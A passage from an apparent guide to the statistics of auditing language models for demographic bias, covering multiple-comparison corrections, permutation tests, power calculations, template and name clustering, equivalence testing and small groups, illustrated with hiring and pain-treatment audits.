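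Holm's method gives the same guarantee but passes more results. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The p-value of 0.009 passes because it is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, but 0.027 is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so testing stops there. The guarantee holds because, if m₀ of the comparisons involve no true difference, at least m₀ tests remain when the first of these is tested, and its cut-off is at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ p-values to fall below 0.05/m₀, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

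The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest and sets the cut-off at rank i to 0.05 × i/m. The auditor finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its cut-off, and reports that result and all results with smaller p-values as significant. Here that rank is 4. The p-value of 0.027 exceeds its own cut-off of 0.025 but still counts as significant because the next p-value, 0.030, is within its cut-off.

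This procedure is valid when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant is valid under any dependence, but it divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For six tests this divisor is 2.45, and none of the six results would be significant at the lower cut-offs.

For the 45 pairs of national origins, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/45 = 0.0011, which corresponds to a gap of about 23 points. The smallest p-value is 0.02 and the next is 0.07, so no pair is significant under the Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

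Correction removes few significant results when the differences are large relative to the noise. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports 368 estimated effects of demographic attributes, of which 281 were significant before correction, compared with about 18 expected by chance. After correction, 276 remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg and 222 under Holm. All 84 significant differences between Black and White people remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

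### Shuffling the labels

An auditor can simulate the null distribution of the maximum disparity instead of correcting 45 separate tests. For national origin, the auditor computes the overall invitation rate of 50%, draws 100 random decisions at that rate for each of ten simulated groups, and records the widest gap between any two groups. Repeating the draw thousands of times gives the distribution. Its 95th percentile is the significance threshold, and the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one is the p-value.

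A permutation test replaces the random draws with the audit's own answers. If the group marker has no effect, any answer could equally well have carried another group's label. The auditor therefore shuffles the labels, recomputes the maximum disparity, and repeats this B times. If b of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the observed gap, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

The ones in the formula count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value is never zero. The method does not assume a normal distribution, and it works for any measure that depends on which answers carry which label, including the maximum average bias.

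When an audit shows the same items under every marker, the auditor has to shuffle the labels separately within each item. Suppose a model sees 100 résumés under ten markers. It always invites the 45 strongest candidates, always rejects the 45 weakest, and decides at random on the other ten. Every group's invitation rate lies between 45% and 55%, so no gap can exceed 10 points. Shuffling answers across résumés would give some groups more strong candidates than others and produce a threshold of about 22 points. This model could never reach that threshold, however unfairly it treated the ten borderline candidates. Shuffling within résumés keeps the candidates balanced and gives a threshold of about 7 points.

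Morla and colleagues prove that this within-item test is valid, but note that it cannot detect disparities using their original measure, the average range within profiles. Swapping labels within a profile doesn't change its highest or lowest score, so every shuffle gives the same average range and the p-value is always 1. They therefore tested the range of the group averages, with 10,000 shuffles for each of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt.

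Four combinations remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, all of them in hiring. The gaps between the highest and lowest group averages were small, from 1.4 to 2.7 points on a scale of 100. The two combinations with unusually wide ranges within profiles were not among the four. In both, no group consistently did better or worse than the others.

A permutation test also needs enough shuffles and enough items. Young and Matthews compared pairs of patient identities by randomly reversing the sign of the difference for each medical case, which is equivalent to swapping the two labels. They started with 10,000 random patterns but increased this to 200,000 after one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although its data had not changed. More patterns could not help with the six cases they wrote themselves, because six signs have only 2⁶ = 64 arrangements.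 The smallest possible p-value was therefore 2/64 = 0.031, so no comparison could pass a correction for seven tests.

### A simulated threshold in practice

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) used a simulated null distribution to test maximum disparities. They had six language models invent people with a stated gender, race or political ideology and then make a decision as each person. In one scenario, the person had to decide whether to evacuate before a possible flood. Three attributes and four scenarios gave 12 cases per model, with 100 invented people per group in each case.

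For each case, Li and colleagues compared the maximum disparity with the 95th percentile of maximum disparities simulated under equal treatment, which accounts for selecting the pair of groups with the largest gap. With 100 people per group and an average rate of 50%, the threshold is about 17 percentage points for three genders, 19 for five ideologies and 20 for six races.

| Model | Significant cases out of 12 |
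|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6 |

Li and colleagues mention no correction across the 12 cases or the six models. With 72 tests at the 5% level, models with no disparities would produce 3.6 significant cases on average, whereas Li and colleagues found 46. The missing correction therefore matters little for the overall result. A Bonferroni correction over all 72 tests would raise the significance threshold for six races from 20 to about 29 points, still below GPT-4o's average maximum disparity of 55 points.

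Multiple testing matters more for GPT-3, because if its 12 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least two significant cases about 12% of the time. Its two significant cases are therefore weak evidence of any disparity. They also do not show that GPT-3 was fairer than later models, because most of its simulated people responded the same way whatever the scenario or attribute.

The study also measured how models portray members of different groups, which is different from how models treat those people. In GPT-4o's simulations, 99 of 100 Asian people obeyed a warning not to attend a protest, while none of the Black people did. This is a striking stereotype, but it would take an audit of hiring or lending to find out whether it affects decisions about real applicants.

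### Counting significant results

An auditor with dozens of tests can also check whether more of them are significant than chance would produce. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did this for models that acted as judges in Chinese criminal cases. They varied 65 attributes one at a time in 1,100 court documents, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each model, they compared each value of an attribute with a reference value, which gave 96 tests of whether the change affected the length of the sentence.

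If N tests are independent and each has a probability τ of being significant by chance, the probability of at least k significant results is

$$\sum_{l=k}^{N}\binom{N}{l}\tau^l(1-\tau)^{N-l}.$$

With 96 tests at the 5% level, chance produces 4.8 significant results on average and ten or more in only about 2% of audits. Hu and colleagues used this method and found significant bias in 14 of 15 models.

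Their formula treats the tests as independent, but tests that share a reference value or the same documents may not be. If the 96 tests consisted of 16 sets of six, and the tests within each set always agreed, ten or more significant results would occur by chance in 19% of audits instead of 2%. The dependence in the real data is probably much weaker, because more than half of the attributes contributed only one test. An auditor can avoid assuming independence by repeatedly shuffling the labels within each document, rerunning all the tests after each shuffle, and comparing the real number of significant results with the numbers from the shuffled data.

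Young and Matthews faced the same problem and chose not to state how many significant results chance would produce. Of their 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05. Independent tests with exact 5% error rates would give about 69 by chance. But nearly half of the comparisons used only the six self-written cases, where a p-value below 0.05 requires all six differences to have the same sign, and many answers did not differ at all. The low count therefore does not mean that the models were fairer than chance.

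A high count shows that some attributes affect the model's decisions, but not which ones. Hu and colleagues found that the defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models and the victim's age in only one. An auditor still has to correct the individual tests for multiple comparisons to identify attributes with a known error rate.

### Which tests belong together

The result of a correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests it covers, a set statisticians call the family. Young and Matthews applied Holm's method separately to families of seven comparisons, each family covering one outcome for one model version, one set of cases and one type of marker. Six of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after this correction, but none did when they instead controlled the false discovery rate over all the comparisons together.

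The separate corrections allow a 5% chance of a false positive in each family. Excluding the six self-written cases, where no result could survive correction, there were 102 families, so chance could produce surviving results in about five. The six surviving comparisons came from five families. All six showed higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients than for White men, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. But four of the six came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and comparisons within a model share the same answers for White men. The differences in pain ratings were also small, at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

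Morla and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons across every combination they tested. They noticed that this would count some hiring results twice, once with 12 profiles and again with 24 that included the same 12, so they kept only the larger set. Four results remained significant in the revised family of tests, compared with six under the original plan and three under the Benjamini-Yekutieli variant. They reported all three counts, so readers can judge how much the change of plan mattered.

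The family of tests included in a multiple-comparisons correction should match the claim being made. An employer deciding whether to use one particular model needs to correct for the groups and outcomes tested on that model. A researcher who searches 24 versions of 17 models and reports the largest disparity as the main finding needs to correct for the comparisons across all those versions and models. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It corrects the tests of individual words within each comparison of groups, but not across its nine subject areas, its models or its measures. It therefore treats patterns across subject areas as descriptive, and recommends that future audits control the false discovery rate at several levels.

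### Bounds for every group at once

Unlike a significance test, a confidence interval also shows how large a gap might be. Simultaneous intervals, which hold for all 45 pairs of national origins at once, extend about 22 points on either side of each observed difference. The interval for the pair with the largest gap therefore runs from −6 to 38 points, compared with 2 to 30 for an ordinary interval.

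Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed simultaneous bounds for large collections of groups, which may overlap. Their method resamples the data many times with a bootstrap. For each resample, it calculates how far each group's disparity moves from its original value and records the largest movement across all groups. It then uses a high percentile of these largest movements to set the margins. The bootstrap supplies only the size of the movements, so it does not inflate the estimated disparities.

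If every group had the same margin, a few tiny groups with unstable averages would make the bounds too wide to be useful for any group. Cherian and Candès therefore scale the movements by group size, so that large groups get narrower bounds. In simulations with 100 or 200 cases, bounds designed to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time, and came closer to 90% with more data.

Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying that a model performs adequately for a group from flagging a group that the model may harm. A false certificate can leave people exposed to unfair decisions, while a false flag mainly leads to further investigation. They therefore control the familywise error rate for certificates but only the false discovery rate for flags.

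They applied both methods to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people divided into about 50 overlapping groups by race, sex and age. They flagged groups in which COMPAS wrongly labelled people as high-risk at a rate more than 5 points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. They flagged nearly every group under 25. Earlier analyses had found a higher rate of such errors for African-American defendants, and the flags showed that this disparity was concentrated among the younger ones.

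### The worst group on fresh data

The winner's curse also affects the group that comes last. Part of its low average is usually bad luck, so the average tends to rise when an auditor tests the group again on new items. Bakshi and colleagues note that selected winners often do worse in later experiments for the same reason.

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval does not account for selecting a group because its observed average was the lowest. If ten groups have the same true average and standard errors of 5 points, the lowest observed average is expected to be about 7.7 points too low. Its ordinary 95% interval contains the true average only if none of the ten observed averages is more than 1.96 standard errors too low, which has a probability of 0.975¹⁰, or 78%.

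The clearest solution is to take the two extreme groups from the first audit and test only those two on new items. Because the new data were not used to choose the groups, the ordinary 14-point margin applies with 100 new résumés per group. This takes 200 model runs, compared with 1,000 for the first audit of national origin. Auditors of human decisions often have only a fixed set of records, but an auditor of a language model can usually write more test cases. Running the old résumés again would not be enough, because each group would keep any advantage or disadvantage it got by chance from the résumés it received.

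Morla and colleagues could check their hiring results this way because they had added 12 new profiles to the original 12. One model, Fable, showed a significant difference on the original profiles when asked to decide directly, but the difference on the new profiles was not close to significant. For another model, Sonnet, the p-value was 0.004 on the original profiles and 0.076 on the new ones.

The direction of the differences was more stable. When Morla and colleagues pooled the results for each set of profiles, White male names had the lowest average of the six groups in both sets. They give a p-value of 0.028 for this agreement, which matches (1/6)², the chance that a group named in advance comes last of six twice. But if the auditor uses the original profiles to choose the group, only the new profiles can test whether it tends to come last. The chance that the same group comes last again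 is 1/6, or about 17%, so the agreement is suggestive but not strong evidence.

An auditor who cannot collect new data can adjust the interval instead. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) describes a conditional interval developed by the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. For each possible true average, the auditor works out the range of results a group would typically show in audits where it came out most extreme. The interval contains every true average whose range includes the observed result.

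The same economists developed a hybrid to avoid the very long intervals that this method gives for near ties. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), it uses the conditional interval when one group's gap is clearly the largest and a simultaneous interval otherwise. The hybrid's guarantee is weaker because the interval contains the true gap in 95% of all audits, but not necessarily in 95% of the audits in which a particular group comes out worst.

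The choice also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Berman and colleagues show that the best correction for a winner's result depends on the decision-maker's aim. In a bias audit, the auditor can use fresh data to estimate the true gap between the two groups they selected. The largest true gap may be greater, because another pair may be further apart.

### Does correction hide harm to small groups?

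Stricter thresholds make real disparities harder to detect, especially for small groups, whose averages are the least certain. Suppose an audit compares nine groups with a reference group of 100 résumés, and one of the nine has only 25. The model invites 50% of the reference group but only 30% of the small one. The audit would detect this 20-point gap about 43% of the time without correction, but only about 15% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons. A company could then describe its model as free of significant bias even though the model rejects many qualified people from one group.

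The objection is right that the correction makes the small group's disparity harder to detect, but dropping it would not protect the group much. The uncorrected audit still misses the disparity more often than not, because 25 résumés provide too little information. It also produces false alarms about other groups, which draw attention away from the people the model actually harms.

Auditors can lower the threshold by naming the most important comparisons before they collect data. With a single planned comparison between the small group and the reference group, the threshold would be about 22 points instead of 31. Vohra and Ravikiran chose one primary test in advance, of whether the difference between Black and White applicants in hiring reversed when models ranked candidates instead of rating them. They corrected their 36 planned comparisons as a separate family and reported later additions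 separately. But this approach covers only the groups the auditor thought of beforehand, so the remaining groups still need exploratory tests.

When an audit tests many groups, controlling the false discovery rate is usually better than controlling the familywise error rate. It detects more of the affected groups when a model harms several, and the extra false flags are acceptable if a follow-up audit comes next. It helps little when only one small group is affected, because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's cut-off for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's.

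The most important safeguard is to report intervals alongside significance verdicts, because "no significant difference" can describe either a precise result close to zero or a very uncertain one. Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence by checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely within a margin the auditor considers negligible. On 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale. The results for offering an opioid were much less precise, with only 170 of 238 differences within 5 percentage points. Neither outcome showed a significant difference after correction across the whole study, but the evidence for equal treatment is much stronger for the pain ratings.

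Vohra and Ravikiran found the same contrast between tasks. Before running a larger follow-up, they chose a margin of 0.067 rank positions, the size of a penalty against Asian applicants reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants above 0.052 positions, which is smaller than the margin. In lending and medical triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty as large as the earlier one remained possible.

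A test for bias starts from the assumption that the model is fair, so a small sample favours the model. Certification in the sense of Cherian and Candès reverses this, because it requires evidence that the gap is smaller than a stated tolerance. If the group with 25 résumés had the same observed average as the reference group, its corrected interval would still extend about 31 points in either direction. An auditor with a tolerance of 10 points would have to withhold the certificate for that group until the company supplied more data.

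## How many items, templates and names an audit needs

A model can also pass an audit because the audit was too small to detect a real gap. An audit's power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. In the invented audit, with 100 résumés per group, a true gap of 5 points between two groups chosen in advance would be statistically significant only about 11% of the time.

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that auditors detect. In the invented audit, only measured gaps above about 14 points are significant, so an auditor who detects the true gap of 5 points will report it as nearly three times its size or more.

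### The sample size for a given gap

Let δ be the true gap between two group averages and τ the standard error of the observed gap. The observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96τ. It is normally distributed around δ with standard deviation τ, so it has an 80% chance of exceeding δ − 0.84τ. The smallest true gap an audit can detect with 80% power is therefore 1.96τ + 0.84τ = 2.80τ, which is called the minimum detectable difference.

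With n independent items per group and an invitation rate of p, τ² is 2p(1 − p)/n. Solving for n gives

$$n = 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{2.80}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

To detect a gap of 5 points near a rate of 50%, the auditor needs n = 0.5 × (2.80/0.05)², or about 1,570 résumés per group. A Bonferroni correction over the 45 pairs of national origins raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.26, and therefore the 2.80 in the formula to 4.10, so the auditor needs about 3,400 per group. With Tukey's range test, which is slightly less strict, the auditor needs about 3,200.

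| True gap (points) | Items per group, one planned comparison | Items per group, 45 pairs with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,800 | 21,000 |
| 5 | 1,570 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 390 | 840 |
| 20 | 98 | 210 |

An audit of ten groups with 3,400 résumés each needs 34,000 answers. Model answers are cheap, and Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 of them from commercial providers in their audit of pain treatment. Realistic cases, varied templates and suitable names are harder to obtain.

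### Giving every group the same items

These numbers assume that each group has its own résumés. If the auditor instead pairs every résumé with every marker, errors shared by the groups cancel when the auditor calculates the gap. The required number of résumés per group is then multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the answers to the same résumé under two markers.

For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can work from the flip rate f, the share of résumés on which the decision changes with the marker. The difference between the two decisions on a résumé is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is δ and the average of its square is f, so its variance is f − δ². The required number of résumés is therefore

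$$n = \left(\frac{2.80}{\delta}\right)^2\left(f-\delta^2\right).$$

With a flip rate of 10%, an auditor needs about 310 résumés to detect a 5-point gap between two groups, which means 620 answers instead of the 3,140 needed without pairing. With a flip rate of 20%, the auditor needs about 620 résumés. At 50%, the two answers to a résumé are almost unrelated, so pairing barely reduces the number of answers needed.

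The analysis also has to account for the pairing. If the auditor applied the formula for independent groups to these 310 résumés, the standard error would be 4.0 points instead of 1.8, and a 5-point gap would not be significant.

The school-hiring audit by Gaebler and colleagues shows how much pairing can help. They first calculated impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by another's, for the 801 real applicants. The estimates were too imprecise to establish whether GPT-3.5 favoured any group. About 360 applicants were Black, 310 White and 80 Hispanic, and 23% of all applicants received the top rating. Even if exactly 23% of each group had received it, the 95% interval would have run from about 0.64 to 1.57 for the Hispanic-to-White impact ratio and from 0.76 to 1.32 for the Black-to-White ratio. Both intervals include ratios below four-fifths.

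The eight versions of each application gave much more precise results. Gaebler and colleagues treated each original application as one cluster when they calculated the errors, because its eight versions share almost all their content. Their extended study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), gives results for 11 models in its *Supplemental Material*. Repeated ratings of the same applicant had a variance of about 0.5 on the five-point scale, and the researchers expected to detect differences of 0.1 points. The formula supports this, giving a minimum detectable difference of about 0.07 points for two versions per race and 801 applications, if random variation between ratings is the only source of error.

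The gaps correspond to differences of only a few percentage points in hiring rates. By contrast, impact ratios calculated from the real applicants would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule for almost every model, for at least one choice of passing rating. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant the top rating, so its ratio was zero. A ratio this extreme can easily occur when a model rarely gives a rating, and it is weak evidence of how the model would treat two equally qualified applicants.

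### Prompts that share a template

A template is a text with slots for the group marker and sometimes for other details. An auditor can fill eight templates in enough ways to produce 1,000 pairs of prompts, but those pairs are not independent observations, because if the wording of one template happens to widen the gap, it does so in all 125 of its pairs.

Suppose the true gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and the differences within a template vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. With T templates and N pairs in total, the standard error of the average gap is

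$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}}.$$

The table assumes 1,000 pairs, a $\sigma_T$ of 10 points and a $\sigma_e$ of 31 points, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 10%.

| Templates | Pairs per template | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 80 |
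| 25 | 40 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 216 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 544 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1,000 |

With eight templates, the standard error cannot fall below 3.5 points, however many prompts the auditor makes from them. Writing new templates reduces the error far more than filling the same ones again.

Few audits use many templates. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) report in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* that studies of masked language models, which predict hidden words in a sentence, commonly use two to five. Shrestha and colleagues used six and analysed them with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that treats the templates as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. The researchers treated the words for personality traits the same way.

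Their model allows some templates to produce higher scores than others for everyone, but it assumes that the gap between men and women is the same in every template. This is a weakness because a template's general level cancels in a paired audit, while variation in the gap from template to template limits precision. Under the model's assumption, the standard error keeps shrinking as the auditor adds sentences to the same six templates.

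Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the effects of age, race and gender differ between their 70 decision questions. They also tried calculating the gap for each question, averaging the 70 gaps, and computing the standard error from their spread. This simpler method gave very similar estimates and error bars. It is a good default when every template appears with every group, because it requires no special software and counts each template once.

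*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) shows the danger of ranking attributes on a few templates. Veldanda gave five models 80 scenarios, each with a fixed decision such as a rejected loan, and asked them to explain the decision. Each scenario had two versions with different names. Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and reading level, and calculated an effect size (Cohen's d) for each.

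| Attribute | Templates | Pairs of explanations | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 8 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Combinations of attributes | 7 | 35 | 0.72 |
| Race | 29 | 145 | 0.71 |
| Age | 15 | 75 | 0.68 |
| Gender | 21 | 105 | 0.65 |

Religion ranked worst, but its 40 pairs came from only eight templates, each given to five models. If the models react to a template in similar ways, the 40 pairs contain little more information than eight pairs would. Veldanda also advises caution because of the small sample and calls the largest effects for religion preliminary.

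The effect sizes have another problem, because Veldanda calculated them from absolute differences, which chance alone keeps above zero. If the two explanations differed only by normally distributed noise, the mean absolute difference divided by the standard deviation of those absolute differences would be about 1.32, which is higher than the average effect size for any attribute in the table. The significance tests also compared absolute differences with zero, so their tiny p-values do not establish that the models treated the groups differently.

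Signed differences are more informative. Explanations for Muslims contained on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than explanations for Christians (p = 0.032). But this test counted all 40 pairs separately. Averaging the five models' results within each template would leave eight values, and a two-sided sign test would be significant only if all eight had the same sign, since seven out of eight gives p = 0.07.

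### Prompts that share a name

Pairing cannot remove the effects of individual names. The same template can be used with every group, but each name usually belongs to only one. If a model responds less favorably to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race or sex, that response still changes the group's average.

Suppose individual names shift the invitation rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one name per group, this variation alone gives the estimated gap between two groups a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, no matter how many résumés the audit uses. The standard error falls to 3.0 points with two names per group and to 0.9 with 20.

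Measuring the largest disparity makes this problem worse. With ten groups and one name each, the expected maximum disparity is 3.08 × 3, or about 9 points, even if the model has no preference between the groups. Using twenty names per group would reduce it to about 2 points.

Gaebler and colleagues selected 20 pairs of first and last names from North Carolina voter records for each combination of race and sex. They reanalysed the ratings with a mixed-effects model that included a separate effect for each name. The name effects were small, and the gaps between groups barely changed. Name effects can therefore be small, but an auditor who uses only one name per group cannot check whether they are.

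### The pain-management audit

Young and Matthews carried out their audit in November 2026, partly because doctors undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. They first tested four open-weight models on six cases they had written, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. They then tested 24 versions of 17 models on the same cases. They also tested 17 of those versions on 50 cases that a clinician wrote for the Q-Pain dataset. For the Q-Pain cases, the models rated the pain and decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

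A pilot revealed a flaw that a larger sample would not have fixed. The cases included the patient's own pain rating, which two of the four models copied in every answer and the other two copied in 83% and 61% of answers. Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing, so that the models had to judge the pain themselves.

Each patient was compared with a White man who had the same case and, where possible, the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while generating an answer. Sharing a seed should make the two answers more alike and the difference between them less noisy, but the benefit varied. For one local model, Qwen 3.8 27B with reasoning off, changing the patient's identity changed the answer only 18% as often with a shared seed as with different seeds. Sharing a seed had no benefit for 11 of the 22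 versions that accepted one, including all those with reasoning on, probably because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

In the six self-written cases, each combination of race and sex had two names. Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups 0.03 to 0.12 points higher than that of White men. Most of this gap came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. On average, the other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only Baker might have concluded that the model rates White men's pain lower. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they treat the name's effect as a hypothesis.

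The audit also shows how clustering affects power. For the four original models, Young and Matthews calculated minimum detectable differences of 0.08 to 0.17 points for pain and 4 to 14 percentage points for strong opioids, excluding results that did not vary. These figures treat the 30 or 60 pairs in each comparison as independent, although they came from only six cases. When Young and Matthews treated each case as the unit of analysis, some 95% intervals for opioids extended to 25 percentage points below zero or 20 above it. For the Q-Pain cases, they used the case as the unit from the start, and the minimum detectable differences were at most 0.18 points for pain and 8.7 percentage points for offering an opioid.

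None of the four original models showed the pattern Young and Matthews had expected, which was lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for patients with Black and Hispanic names. On the Q-Pain cases with stated race, 15 of the 17 versions rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', typically by about 0.03 points. When names replaced the race labels, 12 of the 17 did. The differences between models were far larger. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

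The audit covers short prompts and short, structured answers. Young and Matthews did not preregister their analysis, and they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first results.

### Showing that a gap is small

In the invented audit, the 2-point gap between the sexes is not significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 14 points, so the model could still strongly favour either sex.

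To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses a margin M, the largest gap that would be negligible, and assumes the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The auditor then runs two tests, one to reject a gap of −M or lower and one to reject a gap of M or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the gap is negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

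Showing that two groups are equal within a margin takes slightly more data than detecting a gap of the same size. If the true gap is zero, each of the two one-sided tests needs 90% power for both to succeed 80% of the time. The sum of the z-values then rises from 2.80 to 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93, so a margin of 5 points requires about 1,710 independent résumés per group.

To show that the maximum disparity among ten groups is below 5 points, an auditor has to test every pair of groups against that margin, and every pair has to pass. The auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because the conclusion can be false only if a pair with a true gap of 5 points or more passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But even the widest observed gap has to fit within the margin, so the auditor needs about 3,700 résumés per group for 80% power, even if all ten groups are truly equal.

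The conclusion depends on the margin. For pain, Young and Matthews chose one point, half the change that earlier research found clinically important for patients with chronic pain. All 574 differences in pain ratings passed. They acknowledge that one point is generous, so they also reported the smallest margin that every difference on the Q-Pain cases would have passed, 0.253 points.

For opioids, the equivalence margin was 10 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, 9 of the 238 differences in offering an opioid failed the equivalence test, and the margin would have had to be 16.3 points for all of them to pass. With the six cases they wrote themselves, Young and Matthews could not establish equivalence for all groups in any of the four original models.

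A model can also pass an equivalence test because the cases are too easy. Nine of the 17 versions offered an opioid to the White male patients at least 95% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B offered one to every patient. Its group differences were therefore zero, but this doesn't show whether it would treat groups equally when the decision is less obvious. Auditors should include borderline cases and report the outcome rates alongside the equivalence results.

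### What to do about small groups

When a group has too few test cases, the best remedy is usually to write more. But combining several attributes can produce more groups than an auditor can test well, and the alternatives to writing more cases all have drawbacks.

Dropping a small group makes the remaining estimates more reliable, but the audit can then no longer detect disparities affecting that group. Merging it with another group can hide a disparity. Suppose a model invites 30% of 25 applicants from one group and 50% of 75 applicants from another. The merged group has an invitation rate of 45%, so the smaller group's 20-point gap from a reference group at 50% shrinks to 5 points. If the larger group's rate were about 57%, the gap would disappear.

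Partial pooling uses a hierarchical model to shrink group averages towards the overall mean, like the shrinkage correction for a maximum, with the most shrinkage for small groups. Suppose true group rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A group of 25 applicants has a standard error of about 10 points, so its own average gets a weight of 5²/(5² + 10²) = 0.2. If its observed rate is 30%, the pooled estimate is 46%. A group of 400 with the same observed rate gets a weight of 0.8 and an estimate of 34%.

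Across many groups, pooling cuts the typical error for a group of 25 from 10 points to about 4.5, but it would also shrink a real 20-point penalty for one such group to about 4 points. An auditor who uses pooling should report the raw averages and group sizes next to the pooled estimates.

The mixed-effects model of Tamkin and colleagues pools data across decision questions but not across groups. For example, it pulls the estimated effect of race on a visa decision towards the average effect over all 70 questions, but it does not pull the estimates for Black and Asian people towards each other. It reduces the data needed on groups by adding up separate effects of age, race and gender, so seven numbers describe the differences between all 135 combinations. This works well if the effects add up, but it cannot detect a penalty that applies only to, say, older Black women. Tamkin and colleagues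 list this as a limitation.

**Averaging over the worst groups.** *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the maximum with the conditional value-at-risk, which averages the gaps of the groups furthest from the overall mean, such as the worst 20%. Because the gaps are absolute, groups that a model treats unusually well count too. The table applies this measure to the invented national origin data and to the two invented models with ten groups. In one model, a single group is an outlier at 30%. In the other, some groups are at 40% and the rest at 60%.

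| Share of groups averaged | National origin (points) | One outlier (points) | Two equal camps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Worst 20% | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 50% | 5.8 | 5.2 | 10 |
| All groups | 3.4 | 3.6 | 10 |

With ten groups, the worst 10% is a single group, so the first row is the maximum average bias. The last row is the mean absolute deviation. Averaging over two groups reduces the outlier's gap from 18 points to 10.

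An auditor may need far fewer observations to test the conditional value-at-risk of bias across groups than to test the maximum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that any reliable test of the maximum average bias on randomly sampled people needs a number of observations at least proportional to the number of groups. For a fixed gap, their test of the conditional value-at-risk needs a number at most proportional to the square root of the number of groups. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 groups, the square root of which is 32. These results describe how the requirement grows with the number of groups, not exactly how many people an auditor needs.

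If the auditor can choose which groups to sample and obtain at least two people from any of them, the number of observations needed does not depend on the number of groups. It grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect, so halving ε takes 16 times as many observations. Estimating the largest disparity directly takes a number of observations that grows with the number of groups divided by ε². If the unknown constants in both formulas were equal, the new method would need less data to detect a 5-point gap only when there are more than 400 groups. It is therefore better suited to audits of many combined attributes than to an audit of ten national origins. The test shows only whether a disparity exists, so the auditor needs a follow-up audit to find out which groups it affects.

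## Variation between runs and between wordings of the same audit

Two audits can use the same model, résumés and group markers and still report different disparities, partly because the model's answers vary randomly. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word and usually draws one at random, so an identical prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always produce the most probable word, but some models hosted on a provider's computers still give different answers to the same prompt.

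Other differences come from choices that auditors and providers make, including the precision of the model's arithmetic, the wording of the prompt, whether the model rates or ranks people, and which judge model, if any, scores the answers.

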